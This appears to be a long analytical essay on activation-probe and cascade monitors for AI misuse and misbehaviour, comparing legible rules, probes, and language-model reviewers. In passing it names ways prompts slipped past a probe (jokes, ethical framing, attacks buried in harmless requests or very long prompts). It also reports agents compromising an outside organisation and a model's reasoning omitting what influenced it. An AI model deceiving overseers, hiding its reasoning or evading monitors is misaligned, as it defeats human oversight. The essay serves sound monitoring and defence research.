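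Counterfactuals can be hard to check thoroughly, because sometimes a decision changes only when several things change together, and the number of combinations grows exponentially. With ten suspect words in a flagged message, there are 1,023 ways to delete at least one of them. A company that chooses which counterfactuals to disclose can also leave out the embarrassing ones. Huang and Grote therefore suggest letting people test a limited number of changes themselves. This would be risky for a misuse monitor, because an attacker could use the same tests to find wording that gets past it.

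Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026), in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*, prove that several popular explanation methods can show at most that a model errs on some case similar to the person's own. That isn't enough to overturn the decision. They recommend three other kinds of evidence:

- The system had wrong information about the person.
- The system ignored something relevant, such as the drafts that show a student wrote an essay unaided.
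- Equally good models disagree about the case.

The last uses the Rashomon effect for a new purpose. Suppose a developer trains a monitor 100 times, varying only arbitrary choices such as the random starting weights, and 60 versions flag a conversation while 40 don't. Whichever verdict is correct, at least 40 of the versions are wrong, so the user has good grounds to ask for a review.

None of this evidence shows that a monitor must be readable. A toxicologist flagged for asking about nerve agents mainly needs to be told of the decision and which policy it concerned, and to reach someone who can reverse it. A readable rule would help that reviewer see which condition was met and ask whether it should have counted. Contestability is therefore a strong argument for notice and human review, but a more modest one for legible monitors.

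### From named columns to unnamed activations

The case for requiring a legible monitor depends most on the claim that it would be nearly as accurate as an illegible one. Rudin's evidence for that claim comes mainly from tables whose columns have meanings. People can read the rule "more than three prior offences" because they know what "prior offences" means. Activation values have no such names, so a short rule about them would be as hard to understand as a long one. Before anyone can use a simple model as a legible monitor, someone has to describe the activations in terms people understand.

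Rudin acknowledges that the choice of algorithm matters much more for raw data such as pixels and sound files, and that a rule about a few pixels would make no sense. For images she proposes a different kind of legibility. Her colleagues built networks that compare parts of a new photograph with parts of training photographs. Such a network classifies a bird as a clay-colored sparrow because its head and throat resemble those of known clay-colored sparrows. The networks calculate their answers from these comparisons, and they were about as accurate as the networks they were adapted from.

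A monitor could similarly match a passage to passages from known attacks. A reviewer would see which attack the passage resembled, but might not know in what respect, because the network learns its own measure of similarity.

Rudin's account of noise also makes monitors a hard case for the Rashomon argument. She says that complex neural networks dominate vision and language because those problems have little noise. A photograph that contains a chair always contains a chair, and a request for a nerve agent recipe is similarly clear. Other requests are noisier, since a student and a poisoner can type the same question. The argument may apply to the noisier requests, but it gives much less reason to expect a simple monitor to match a complex one on the clear requests.

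*GateWatch* (Spanioli and David, 2026) is the most direct attempt to apply the view to activations. It builds short logical rules from sparse autoencoder features. In its example, a monitor flags a message as spam if a feature for offers fired anywhere and a feature for addressing someone personally didn't fire on the last token. The monitor flags "Get your free prize" but not "Thanks, John".

Across 24 classification tasks on Google's Gemma-2-9B, rules with an average of 3.8 features were 80.5% accurate. A probe using all 16,384 features from one layer reached 81.7%, and the best ordinary activation probe reached 83.8%. The rules had an advantage because they could use every token and all 42 layers, while the probes read only the last token at one layer. When Spanioli and David restricted the rules in the same way, the rules' accuracy fell to 74.0%, 9.8 percentage points below the best ordinary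 probe.

A further test shows that accuracy is lost when the activations are reduced to a few named features. Spanioli and David gave the features in each rule to four standard classifiers, including a small neural network, but these were at most about 0.1 points more accurate than the rules. Rudin would expect a simple rule to do as well as a complex model once the inputs have names. No classifier can tell apart two prompts that have opposite labels but activate the same selected features. In detecting sadness in tweets, such collisions affected 95% of examples when eight features were used and 0.2% when 128 were used, but a rule with 128 inputs is no longer easy to read.

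The rules did best on tasks that depend on which concepts appear in a text, such as spotting clickbait, where they beat the full-feature probe by 2.6 points on average. They trailed it by 5.6 points on tasks that depend on how ideas relate to each other. Misuse monitors have to do both, since they must notice a toxin and work out whether the user wants to make it or treat someone exposed to it. Another weakness is that some of the feature descriptions, which a language model wrote, are vague or wrong. Spanioli and David also haven't tested whether practitioners find the rules easier to understand than a linear probe's largest weights.

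Rudin considers two policies less strict than a ban on opaque models. The first would forbid an opaque model in certain high-stakes uses whenever an equally accurate readable one exists. In the GateWatch tests, the short rules were the most accurate option on 8 of the 24 tasks, so under this policy developers could have kept an opaque probe for the other 16. The second, weaker policy would only require organisations to report how accurate a readable alternative is. A developer could comply by training a readable monitor on the same data and publishing its misses and false alarms beside those of the opaque one.

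## The case for an opaque alarm followed by a readable review

A monitoring system can contain both an accurate monitor and a readable one, so a developer may not have to choose between them. On this third view, an alarm may be opaque as long as it only selects exchanges for review. A reviewer then reads each one and gives reasons for blocking the reply, stopping the agent or doing nothing. Similarly, an airport metal detector beeps without explanation, but a guard searches the passenger before anyone calls the police.

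OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring*, a guide for outside developers, also treats a flag as a sign that an agent's actions need review, not as proof that the agent disobeyed its instructions or that the user broke a policy.

Under this arrangement, people who judge monitors by their errors can screen traffic with whichever probe misses least, while those who want legibility still get reasons whenever a decision goes against someone, which is when a wrongly suspended researcher needs them. Whether the arrangement is a good one depends on how often the alarm misses something it should flag and how far anyone can trust the reviewer's reasons.

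### How a cascade sorts its cases

The usual way to combine the two stages is a cascade, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes some cases to a costlier one. With invented thresholds, it works like this:

1. A probe scores every exchange.
2. If the score is below 0.2, the system clears the exchange and nobody looks at it again.
3. If the score is above 0.95, the system flags the exchange immediately.
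4. If the score is in between, the system refers the exchange to a reviewer, who decides.

Step 3 fits this view poorly because an exchange that scores 0.97 gets a verdict without reasons. A developer can avoid that by dropping the upper threshold and sending every suspicious exchange to review. Anthropic's production cascade does this, and Cunningham and colleagues point out that its first stage can flag more traffic because a flag leads to escalation rather than refusal. Alternatively, the developer can keep the upper threshold but allow only a reversible response, such as a short pause.

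If the system acts only when the reviewer confirms an alarm, its error rates are simple products:

share of harmful cases caught = s₁ × s₂

share of harmless cases flagged = f₁ × f₂

Here s₁ and f₁ are the shares of harmful and harmless cases that the first stage refers, and s₂ and f₂ are the shares of those referred harmful and harmless cases that the reviewer confirms. Since no share can exceed 1, a reviewer can remove false alarms but can't recover an attack that the first stage cleared.

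The average number of operations per token is c₁ + r × c₂, where c₁ is the number the probe uses, c₂ the number the review uses, and r the share of traffic referred for review. The earlier estimates were 377,000 operations for a simple probe and eight billion for a text classifier. If the probe refers 5.5% of traffic, the average is about 440 million operations per token. The probe accounts for less than a thousandth of that, so the average depends almost entirely on how much traffic it refers.

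### Probes against language models

McKenzie and colleagues, whose probes for high-stakes conversations have come up several times already, describe their work as the first to put activation probes in a cascade with language-model monitors. They began by comparing six probes that differ in how they combine information from the tokens. Three used the mean, the maximum or the learned attention weights described earlier, and the other three worked as follows:

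- The last-token probe ignores everything before the final token.
- The "max of rolling means" probe averages over a window of 40 tokens, slides the window along the text, and keeps the highest average.
- The softmax probe takes a weighted average in which high-scoring tokens count for more.

The attention, softmax and mean probes did best, with only small differences between them, and the last-token probe consistently did badly. McKenzie and colleagues suggest that the stakes of a conversation often depend on all of it, whereas a single alarming word can determine a maximum.

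The training set consisted of about 8,000 synthetic examples. GPT-4o rated each one for stakes and for its own confidence, both out of ten, and the team discarded examples with stakes of 4 to 7 or confidence below 8. The test set had 6,461 examples, about half of them high-stakes, from six outside datasets, including medical transcripts, mental health discussions, requests for harmful help and attacks in several languages. In a summary of the project, McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues report that human annotators agreed with GPT-4o's labels 86.7% of the time, but with each other only 77.6%.

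The team also removed ambiguous examples from the test set. This makes the labels more trustworthy, but it makes the test easier than live traffic and removes many of the cases a cascade would most need to refer for review.

The team compared the probes with language models of between one billion and 70 billion parameters. For the prompted versions, they showed a model the conversation followed by a high-stakes and a low-stakes assessment, and measured which one the model gave the higher probability. Asking the model directly often produced a refusal. For the fine-tuned versions, they replaced the model's output layer with a classifier and trained the whole model on the synthetic examples.

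The best probes had a mean AUROC just above 0.91, higher than that of the one-billion-parameter models and several with eight to 12 billion parameters, but lower than that of a fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B and the two largest prompted models. They needed about a million times less computation than the language models they matched, not counting the computation that produced the activations. At a 1% false positive rate, however, the best language model caught 55% of high-stakes cases, while the best probe caught 43%. McKenzie and colleagues conclude that neither probes nor most of the language models could work alone where a false alarm directly affects a user. The probes caught far more at false positive rates of 20% to 40%, which are tolerable if a false alarm only triggers a second check.

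The probes also improved quickly with examples from the setting where they would be used. According to McKenzie and colleagues, 32 such examples raised the mean AUROC from 0.91 to 0.94, and 256 raised it above 0.97, higher than that of any language model they tested. The comparison somewhat favors the probes, because the team didn't give the fine-tuned language models the same extra examples.

### What the combination gained

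To build the cascade, McKenzie and colleagues ranked all the conversations by probe score and sent those closest to the median to a language model for a second score. They used the median because the probes consistently underestimated the stakes, so a score of 0.5 didn't mark the point of greatest doubt. The final score for each of these conversations was the average of its two scores.

Combining the probe with a language model worked better than using either alone, except with the language model that required the most compute. A cascade that sent 40% of cases to the fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B did as well as having that model judge every case. Even a one-billion-parameter model that was worse than the probe improved the probe's results, which suggests that the two make different mistakes. No cascade beat the prompted 70-billion-parameter model at its best, though some came close with a fraction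 of the compute. Kramár and colleagues at Google also found that pairing probes with a prompted language model gave good accuracy with little compute.

These results support cascades in general more than they support this particular view. Referring the cases nearest the median makes sense when half of all cases are high-stakes, as in the test set. If only one exchange in 10,000 is harmful, the exchanges near the median are almost all harmless, and the reviewer would read those while the suspicious ones at the top of the ranking went unreviewed. A live system for catching rare harms has to refer high scores instead, but McKenzie and colleagues found that referring the top or bottom of the ranking worked less consistently on their data.

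The second stage in these experiments also produced a number without reasons, and the probe's number still made up half of the final score. The experiments don't show whether a reviewer who writes an explanation and decides alone would be more or less accurate.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI has since built a cascade whose later stages do investigate. It expanded its internal monitoring in the summer of 2026, after AI agents running a cybersecurity test compromised an outside organisation's systems. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, August 2026) describes activation classifiers that run at every token the company's models generate. They pass possible problems to a series of automated investigators, each using more computation than the last. The investigators examine the agent's actions, any available reasoning and the full sequence of events, looking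 for data theft, unauthorised access, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards.

OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its monitoring system flags concerning activity. If the monitoring system identifies a likely breach of a critical security boundary, it pages the safety, security and research teams. Those teams then have 30 minutes to show conclusively that the alarm is false, and the company expects them to pause the activity if they can't. An alarm that nobody can explain should therefore stop the work. This is a sensible default when the monitored agent might be breaching security, although a fast agent could do a lot of damage before either 30-minute period ends.

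OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the models being monitored, but doesn't break that figure down by stage. If its probes use about as little compute as the simple ones in the earlier estimate, the investigators account for nearly all of the overhead.

In a fuller account that October, OpenAI listed three ways to evaluate the system: tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks, audits of current internal traffic, and red-teaming, in which people or models attack the system.

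The public version uses a similar design against misuse. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) explains that when activation classifiers suggest in a higher-risk setting that the model is about to produce harmful content, the system pauses the reply on the user's screen. A separate check then decides whether the content is harmful. If it is, the system blocks it; otherwise, the reply resumes. Concerning conversations also go to a "safety reasoner", a language model trained to decide which category of threat, if any, a reply belongs to. A category such as "chained exploit development" is only a limited explanation, but a user or an auditor can dispute it, whereas they have no way to dispute a score of 0.97.

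Astra has a separate monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself, which reads the agent's reasoning and actions. In some products, users can read why it paused a task and decide whether to resume. OpenAI warns that detailed explanations aren't always available, partly because it has promised some customers not to retain their data. Some conversations can't be resumed, including those the monitor stops in OpenAI's API. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) adds that the checks may slow or stop legitimate work, even work with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. An alarm can therefore disrupt a user's work before any review has finished, and the user may not receive the promised explanation.

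### Five attacks that nobody reviews

Suppose a service handles a million exchanges, of which 100 are harmful. An opaque first stage refers 55,000 exchanges for review, including 95 of the harmful ones. The reviewer correctly confirms 90 of those 95 as harmful, but also wrongly confirms 549 of the 54,905 harmless referrals, or 1%.

| Outcome | Harmful | Harmless | Written reasons? |
|---|---|---|---|
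| First stage clears the exchange | 5 | 944,995 | No |
| Reviewer clears it | 5 | 54,356 | Yes |
| Reviewer confirms the alarm | 90 | 549 | Yes |

The review is worth having because it cuts the number of harmless exchanges the service interrupts from 54,905 to 549. Each of the 55,000 referrals also comes with an explanation that someone can check, including the five harmful ones that the reviewer wrongly cleared. An engineer can read those five explanations, see, for example, that the reviewer accepted a user's false claim to be a vaccine researcher, and change the reviewer's instructions.

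The other five harmful exchanges leave only a low score, so if one of them comes to light after an attack, the engineer will learn little more than that the probe gave it 0.08. The cascade provides explanations for its alarms and its reviewer's mistakes, but not for the harmful exchanges missed by the probe, which checks all traffic, and those misses may do the most harm.

McKenzie and colleagues wrote difficult prompts by hand and found several ways to lower their probe's scores. Jokes sometimes lowered them, as did ethical language in an unethical request, such as advocacy of "responsible money laundering". Another prompt asked for a three-day itinerary for Barcelona and then for precise instructions on harassing people in the street. A competent reviewer would notice the request about harassment, but would never see the prompt if its score were low enough.

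### Looking where the alarm was silent

An operator can lower the first-stage threshold so that fewer attacks get past without review, but this increases the number of reviews. If the service in the example had to refer 20% of its traffic to catch 99 of the 100 attacks, it would need 200,000 reviews instead of 55,000. That is about 36,000 more reviews for each additional attack referred.

The more direct reply is to also send the reviewer a random sample of cleared exchanges, so that a miss has a chance of being found and explained. But rare misses are hard to find this way. The 945,000 cleared exchanges in the example contain five attacks, and a random sample of 10,000 has only about a 5% chance of including any of them. For a 95% chance, the operator would have to review about 426,000, which defeats the purpose of a cascade.

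A clean sample doesn't prove much either. If the operator samples 10,000 cleared exchanges and finds no attacks, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of all cleared exchanges are harmful. But 0.03% of 945,000 is about 284, so the first stage could have missed that many attacks and caught only 95, or one in four. A sample of this size would reveal a first stage that had broken down badly, but not one that misses 5% of attacks when it should miss 1%.

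Sampling can find more misses if it concentrates on exchanges that scored just below the threshold for referral. Suppose the 50,000 highest-scoring cleared exchanges contain four of the five misses. Reviewing 10,000 of those at random gives a 59% chance of finding at least one. The operator still needs to sample some of the lowest-scoring exchanges, because an attack like the Barcelona itinerary may score far below the threshold.

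Planted attacks avoid the problem of rarity because the operator knows how many there are. If testers plant 300 attacks in the traffic and the first stage refers 285, its miss rate on those attacks is 5%. But real attackers may try something the testers didn't, so OpenAI's plan to combine simulated attacks with audits of real traffic is better than either alone. OpenAI has said of an earlier monitor, which read agents' reasoning and actions, that it couldn't yet confidently measure miss rates on open-ended real traffic, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

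Retraining the probe on the samples would probably not bring the large improvement that 32 examples brought in the experiments, because half of those examples were high-stakes. A random sample of cleared traffic would supply thousands of harmless examples and probably no harmful ones. The referral queue supplies plenty of attacks, but they are of the kind the probe already catches.

### Reasons that don't explain the alarm

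The reviewer explains the exchange but doesn't explain why the probe fired. For example, a probe might learn to treat chemistry questions in German as suspicious because most of the German examples in its training data were attacks. When a student in Munich asks in German about fermentation, the probe fires, and the reviewer correctly writes that the student is asking how to brew beer. The student gets an answer after a short delay. The same thing happens to other students, and none of the reviewer's explanations mentions that the questions were flagged because they were in German.

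Defenders of this view have a fairly good answer. Each review records a case where the probe was wrong, so an analyst who sorted thousands of reviews by topic and language would see that German speakers account for far too many of the errors. The analyst could then translate some of the questions into English and check whether the probe's scores fall. This is more work than reading a rule, but it doesn't require a legible probe.

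Agreement between the stages can also mislead. If the probe fires because a message is in German and the reviewer finds a real request for a toxin in it, the operator will count this as a success for the probe. Yet the probe might not have fired on the same request in English. Operators could check for this by translating confirmed attacks as well as false alarms and rerunning the probe.

A harder case is when the probe is right but the transcript looks innocent. One reason to read activations is that they might reveal something the text doesn't, such as an agent's intention to deceive. McKenzie and colleagues leave open whether some dangerous states show up only in activations. If they do, a reviewer who reads only text will dismiss the most valuable alarms and give sensible-sounding reasons for it.

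Letting the reviewer see the model's written reasoning helps only if that reasoning is informative. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than its predecessor to put incriminating information in its written reasoning. A monitor can learn less from Astra's reasoning in large part because it is shorter or nearly empty, and the gap between the two models narrows when Astra reasons at greater length.

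Under a safer rule, a reviewer who finds nothing wrong could close a high-scoring alarm only with positive evidence that it was false. OpenAI's instruction to pause unless staff can conclusively rule out a problem comes close to this, but it covers only the most serious alerts. The reviewer could also use a verbaliser, a language model trained to describe another model's activations in words. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) found such descriptions informative, but the paper's training method doesn't explicitly reward faithfulness.

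### A reviewer that is itself opaque

At five minutes each, people would need about 4,600 hours to review the 55,000 referrals in the example. Most reviewers will therefore be language models, which have far more parameters than any probe and are no easier to inspect.

*How reliably can AI audit AI?* (Hall and Thompson, 2026) describes a large-scale example of the problem. When METR, an independent evaluator of AI systems, investigated the Hugging Face break-in, the agents had left about 1,300 transcripts, often millions of tokens long. METR's small team spent roughly $400,000 on AI models to analyse the evidence, but was unsure how to tell whether the models' reports about the agents were truthful.

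A language model's stated reasons can omit what actually influenced it. In one group of tests, OpenAI changed something in the material it gave Astra, then checked whether another model could detect the influence from Astra's written reasoning. On some health questions involving a patient's opinion, the change shifted Astra's answers, but its reasoning gave what looked like an independent rationale. However, Astra's final answers to the same questions acknowledged the influence more often than its predecessor's did. Astra was working on a task in these tests, not reviewing alarms, but a reviewer is also a language model and could easily leave out what influenced its judgment.

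Defenders can reply that a reason may be useful even if it didn't cause the verdict. Suppose a reviewer writes that the user asked in message 14 how to stabilise a nerve agent. Anyone can open message 14 and check whether this is true and whether the policy forbids it. An appeal court treats a trial judge's written reasons in much the same way, without claiming to know what the judge was thinking. For a user who wants to contest a block, a justification that others can check is probably enough.

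Checking a reviewer's reasons works less well when the reviewer clears an exchange. A person can check the claim that message 14 is dangerous by reading that message, but has to read the whole transcript to check that nothing in it is dangerous. Checking reasons one at a time also doesn't reveal a bias across many cases. For example, a reviewer that is lenient towards users who claim to be doctors could cite a true and relevant fact every time and never mention the job title.

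The operator can test for that bias by removing the job title from a few hundred transcripts and running the review again. If verdicts change often, and more often than when the reviewer repeats an identical case, the job title affects them, even if the written reasons don't mention it. The operator doesn't need to understand the reviewer's internal workings to run this test, and could run it on the opaque probe too.

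## How much accuracy more complex probes add

An opaque probe is worth deploying only if it makes fewer errors than a simpler one would. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* has the most detailed public measurements from a company that uses such probes. It compares more than a dozen probe variants against three Gemini models acting as judges. Unlike a plain linear probe, the best probes in the paper pass each token's activations through a small neural network before scoring the token, and they use a different aggregation rule. Only the neural network makes a token's score harder to interpret, so it matters which of the two changes improves accuracy.

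### Google's test on cyber misuse

Kramár and colleagues trained the probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks among prompts sent to Gemini 2.5 Flash. This task is hard because a request to exploit a software flaw can look much like a request to fix one. Each probe read only the prompt's activations, at a single layer halfway through the model. The training set had about 3,200 examples, nearly all of them short.

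They then tested the probes on nine sets of prompts, four harmless and five harmful. The harmless sets were ordinary coding prompts, security questions (such as how the 2017 Equifax breach worked), longer conversations about security, and coding prompts padded with whole software repositories to an average of more than 900,000 tokens. The harmful sets were short attack requests, conversations that gradually escalate, short attack requests combined with known jailbreaks, attacks that Gemini 2.5 Pro had disguised as stories, and attacks inside prompts padded in the same way.

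To compare designs on one scale, the team used a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ(weight × error rate) / Σ(weight)

The weighted error gives false alarms on ordinary traffic a weight of 50, missed attacks a weight of 5, and false alarms on harmless security questions a weight of 2. The weights reflect how rare attacks are and how little Google wants to interrupt ordinary users. The team trained each design from 100 random starting points, kept the version with the lowest weighted error on validation data, and set its threshold on the same data. Picking the best starting point lowered the test error by 0.8 percentage points on average, compared with a gap of about four points between typical versions of the best and worst designs in the main comparison.

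The linear probe that averages its token scores had a weighted test error of 6.18%. The error was 3.53% for an attention probe, 2.64% for the design the team selected for further work, and 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash prompted to judge each request.

The separate error rates are a better guide than any of these totals. A monitor that never flagged anything would score about 8.8% on the same scale, because harmless traffic carries most of the weight. The published totals also don't follow from the published weights, and come out right only if a missed attack has a weight of 2 instead of 5. With a weight of 5, the four errors would be about 12.3%, 7.3%, 4.2% and 3.1%, so the order stays the same but the linear probe looks much worse. Under an earlier weighting that penalised missed attacks less, the selected design beat Flash, by 0.88% to 1.32%.

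### Finding an attack in 900,000 tokens

The designs differ most on long prompts, and the formulas show why. The linear baseline averages its token scores:

score = (1/n) × Σ w·xⱼ

Here n is the number of tokens and xⱼ is the activation vector of token j. The attention probe first passes each xⱼ through a neural network with two layers of 100 units, which produces a shorter vector yⱼ. It then weights the tokens with q and scores them with v, its two sets of learned weights:

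score = Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)

The selected design, a rolling-window attention probe, calculates the same kind of weighted average over ten tokens at a time and keeps the highest:

score = max over t of [Σ exp(q·yⱼ)(v·yⱼ) / Σ exp(q·yⱼ)], with j running from t − 9 to t

(Both attention designs add up the results from several sets of q and v.)

Suppose a 500-token attack scores 5 on every token, all other tokens score −1, and the alarm sounds when the prompt's score is above 0. The mean is 2 in a 1,000-token prompt, which sets off the alarm, but −0.997 in a 900,000-token prompt, which doesn't. Weighting the tokens by attention helps only slightly. Even if each attack token counts 20 times as much as an ordinary one, the attack makes up only about 1.1% of the total weight in the longer prompt, and the score is about −0.93. A ten-token window that falls inside the attack scores 5 however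 long the prompt is.

Kramár and colleagues also tested a linear probe that keeps a moving average and takes its maximum:

mₜ = 0.5 × (w·xₜ) + 0.5 × mₜ₋₁

This probe is trained in exactly the same way as the linear baseline, and only the scoring rule changes.

| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Weighted test error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, mean | 99.13% | 0.5% | 6.18% |
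| Linear, maximum of moving average | 1.73% | 13.55% | 8.63% |
| Attention | 87.88% | 0.0% | 3.53% |
| Rolling-window attention (selected) | 3.03% | 1.23% | 2.64% |
| Attention, also trained on long prompts | 1.34% | 1.17% | 2.38% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 6.06% | 0.7% | 2.04% |

The linear probe missed nearly every long attack before the new scoring rule and caught nearly every one with it. The two attention designs show the same effect. Both have the neural layers, but the one that averages over the whole prompt misses 87.88% of long attacks, while the one that uses windows misses 3.03%.

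The moving average also helped the linear probe on short prompts. The probe's miss rate on known jailbreaks fell from 70.48% to 2.95%, and it still flagged about 1% of ordinary short prompts. But it flagged 75.41% of the harmless conversations about security, up from 8.20%. By the published totals, the moving average made the probe worse overall. If missed attacks had the stated weight of 5, it would have lowered the probe's error from 12.3% to about 8.5%.

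Taking the maximum score over a prompt makes false alarms more likely as the prompt gets longer. If one harmless token in a million gets a high score by accident, a prompt of 1,000 tokens has a 0.1% chance of containing one, and a prompt of 900,000 tokens has a 59% chance. The moving average does little to prevent these false alarms because it gives so much weight to the most recent tokens. A single token scoring 5 among tokens scoring −1 raises the moving average to 2, which is enough to flag the prompt, whereas a plain average over ten tokens would be −0.4. Kramár and colleagues also scored five probes by their maximum over single tokens, without averaging. All five caught nearly every long attack, but the share of harmless long prompts they flagged ranged from 1.85% to 82%.

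The threshold may also partly explain the linear probe's false alarms on long prompts. Kramár and colleagues set it on data without long prompts, so a stricter threshold for long prompts might have removed many of these false alarms. They don't report how many more attacks the probe would then have missed.

Training on long prompts also solved most of the problem without a change of design. But it was 22 times as expensive, because the activations for such prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory.

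The team also gave the problem to AlphaEvolve, a Google system that uses a language model to write and improve programs. AlphaEvolve tried about 2,500 designs and independently found the idea of taking maximums. Its best design had an error of 2.53%, statistically indistinguishable from that of the selected design. Late in the search, its programs began to include comments about hard-to-understand ideas such as "Holographic Attention", probably because one of the prompts had asked for crazy suggestions. A developer who deployed such a probe might be unable to explain even why each part is there.

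### Adding Gemini for the doubtful cases

Kramár and colleagues then built a cascade that refers the selected probe's uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. When about 8% of prompts went to Flash, the cascade had a lower error than either the probe or Flash alone. A cascade could beat Flash alone at roughly one-fiftieth of the cost. The probe alone costs less than one ten-thousandth as much as Flash.

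The confidence intervals are wide, and they overlap for most of the points on the cost curve. The team also plotted the curve by trying thresholds on the test data, which probably makes it look slightly better than it should. Still, the result weakens the case for using a more complex probe. If a language model will judge the doubtful prompts anyway, a more complex probe helps mainly by making fewer confident errors.

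### Scoring rule or neural network?

None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the neural layers. The study defines a probe that averages token scores from a neural network, which would be the natural comparison with the linear baseline, but the main results table omits it. The attention probe adds both neural layers and attention weights to the linear baseline. It reduced misses on short attacks, where length hardly matters, from 13.69% to 9.98%, and false alarms on ordinary prompts from 1.05% to 0.3%. These gains are useful, but the neural layers account for at most part of them.

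Results in the appendices suggest that even these gains are overstated. Kramár and colleagues repeated the comparison on public datasets about ethics, truthfulness and news topics, using Gemma-2-9B. Their linear probe had a median AUROC of 0.814, whereas ordinary logistic regression, which is also linear, had reached 0.944 in earlier work. They say they had tuned their training set-up for probes with at least ten times as many parameters. Their attention probe reached 0.975, so about four-fifths of its lead over the linear probe was due to poor tuning of the linear probe. The linear baseline in the cyber tests may also have been poorly tuned.

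The best sign that the neural layers matter comes from one of those datasets, which covers commonsense moral judgements. The attention probe scored 0.94 on it, compared with 0.86 in the earlier work, and Kramár and colleagues suggest that the neural layers may explain the difference.

*Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (2026) found the opposite when it tested probes for detecting whether an AI agent has read instructions planted by an attacker. On held-out data, linear probes on one layer had a mean AUROC of 0.964, and both kinds of neural probe did worse, with one averaging 0.897. But every probe had the same learning rate and only ten passes through the data, which may have favoured the linear probes, just as the other study's training settings favoured the design that did better there.

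Learned attention weights don't reliably help either. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), an attention probe did about as well as a linear probe with a simple mean when both read a model's ordinary activations, and consistently worse when both read activations converted into a form that can be shared between models. One possible reason is that the attention probe has to learn which tokens matter as well as how to score them, and a training set with few harmful examples gives it little to learn from.

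Better aggregation can improve a probe that stays linear. He, Sel and colleagues (2026), in *Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs*, started from a familiar kind of false alarm, in which a biologist uses an alarming word in a harmless discussion. Probes trained to respond to their highest-scoring tokens learn to react to such words. He and colleagues instead averaged the scores in each window of 16 tokens and trained the probe on the mean of the eight highest windows:

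training score = (1/8) × (sum of the eight highest window averages)

One alarming word can raise the scores of several overlapping windows, but it has less influence than it would under a maximum. During training, the team also penalised the probe for uneven scores on harmless conversations.

The scores here are log-space AUROC, which emphasizes the low false positive rates that matter in deployment by giving the range from 0.1% to 1% as much weight as the range from 1% to 10%. On questions about chemical weapons put to Llama-3.1-8B, the newer linear probe scored 81.7%, an earlier linear probe with 16-token windows scored 78.9%, and a rolling-window attention probe based on Google's scored 70.1%. The three probes ranked in the same order on two other models. Only the rolling-window probe has neural layers, so its last place suggests that neural layers are not the main source of accuracy.

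The choice of which activations to read can matter more than either change. Most probes read the residual stream, the vector that each layer of the model updates. When He and colleagues kept their probe linear but read the output of each layer's feed-forward part instead, its score on chemical weapons rose by 12 points on Llama and by 6.6 and 10.9 points on the other two models. *A BERTology View of LLM Orchestrations* (2026) similarly attributes its gains in detecting toxic messages mainly to the choice of tokens and layers, rather than to a larger classifier.

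### Retraining the end of the model

A probe can be much larger than two small neural layers. In their 2025 comparison, Cunningham and colleagues at Anthropic retrained a copy of the monitored model's final layer to detect requests for help with biological weapons. They compared it with linear probes and with separate classifiers built from smaller models in the same family. Running those classifiers took between 0.6% and 25% as much compute as running the monitored model.

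All the monitors were trained on about 70,000 synthetic prompts, half of them harmful. The harmful test prompts included about 4,000 dangerous questions disguised in various ways, some of which did not appear in the training data, and another 2,500 prompts written by people trying to get past an earlier safety system.

The linear probes' performance again depended heavily on how they aggregated across tokens. The one that averaged over the whole prompt did worse than even the smallest separate classifier. The team then applied a probe trained in the same way to each token and took the maximum of a moving average of its scores. This version performed between the classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much compute as the monitored model, and it added almost no compute.

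A third linear probe reached about the same level. For this probe, the team added a question to the end of the prompt, asking the model whether the preceding text could enable biological harm. The probe read the activations at the end of the question, where the model had already combined the relevant information. The question is in ordinary English and includes a warning that dangerous content may appear as fiction or in code words, so a policy specialist could read it and suggest changes, even though they couldn't interpret the probe's weights.

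The retrained layer outperformed all of the probes. It also slightly outperformed the separate classifier, which uses 25% as much compute as the monitored model, while using only about 4% itself (an illustrative figure, because the true one is confidential). The added complexity improved performance substantially, and no change of scoring rule brought a linear probe close to the retrained layer.

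But retraining the last two, four, eight or 16 layers brought no clear further improvement, and any differences were within the variation between training runs. The retrained monitors also did much worse than separately trained classifiers on data like the training data, even when the two did equally well on the unfamiliar test prompts. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that starting from a larger model helps a monitor generalise. If so, much of the retrained layer's accuracy comes from the model beneath it.

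These results come from the Claude 3 generation, and nobody in the study attacked the new monitors directly.

### Multiplying activations together

Most neural probes give up the simple arithmetic of a weighted sum. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, tried to gain accuracy while keeping arithmetic that a person can take apart. Their "truncated polynomial classifier" starts with a linear probe and adds products of activation values:

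score = w₀ + Σ wᵢzᵢ + Σ wᵢⱼzᵢzⱼ + Σ wᵢⱼₖzᵢzⱼzₖ + …

Here z is the prompt's average activation vector. The first sum runs over single values of z, the second over pairs, and the third over triples. A pair term lets the probe respond when two values are high together, even if neither is informative alone. For instance, suppose z = (2, 3), the single weights are 0.5 and −0.2, and the pair's weight is 0.1. The linear part gives 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, and the pair adds 0.1 × 2 × 3 = 0.6.

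Giving every pair and triple its own weight would be impractical. Gemma-3-27B has 5,376 values in each activation vector, which make about 14 million distinct pairs and 26 billion distinct triples. Oldfield and colleagues therefore build each group of weights from 64 learned directions, so that the products of k values contribute

Σ λᵣ(z·uᵣ)ᵏ, with r running from 1 to 64

Each uᵣ is a direction in activation space, and λᵣ is its weight. The probe has 1,381,889 parameters when it includes products of up to five values, compared with 5,377 for the linear probe.

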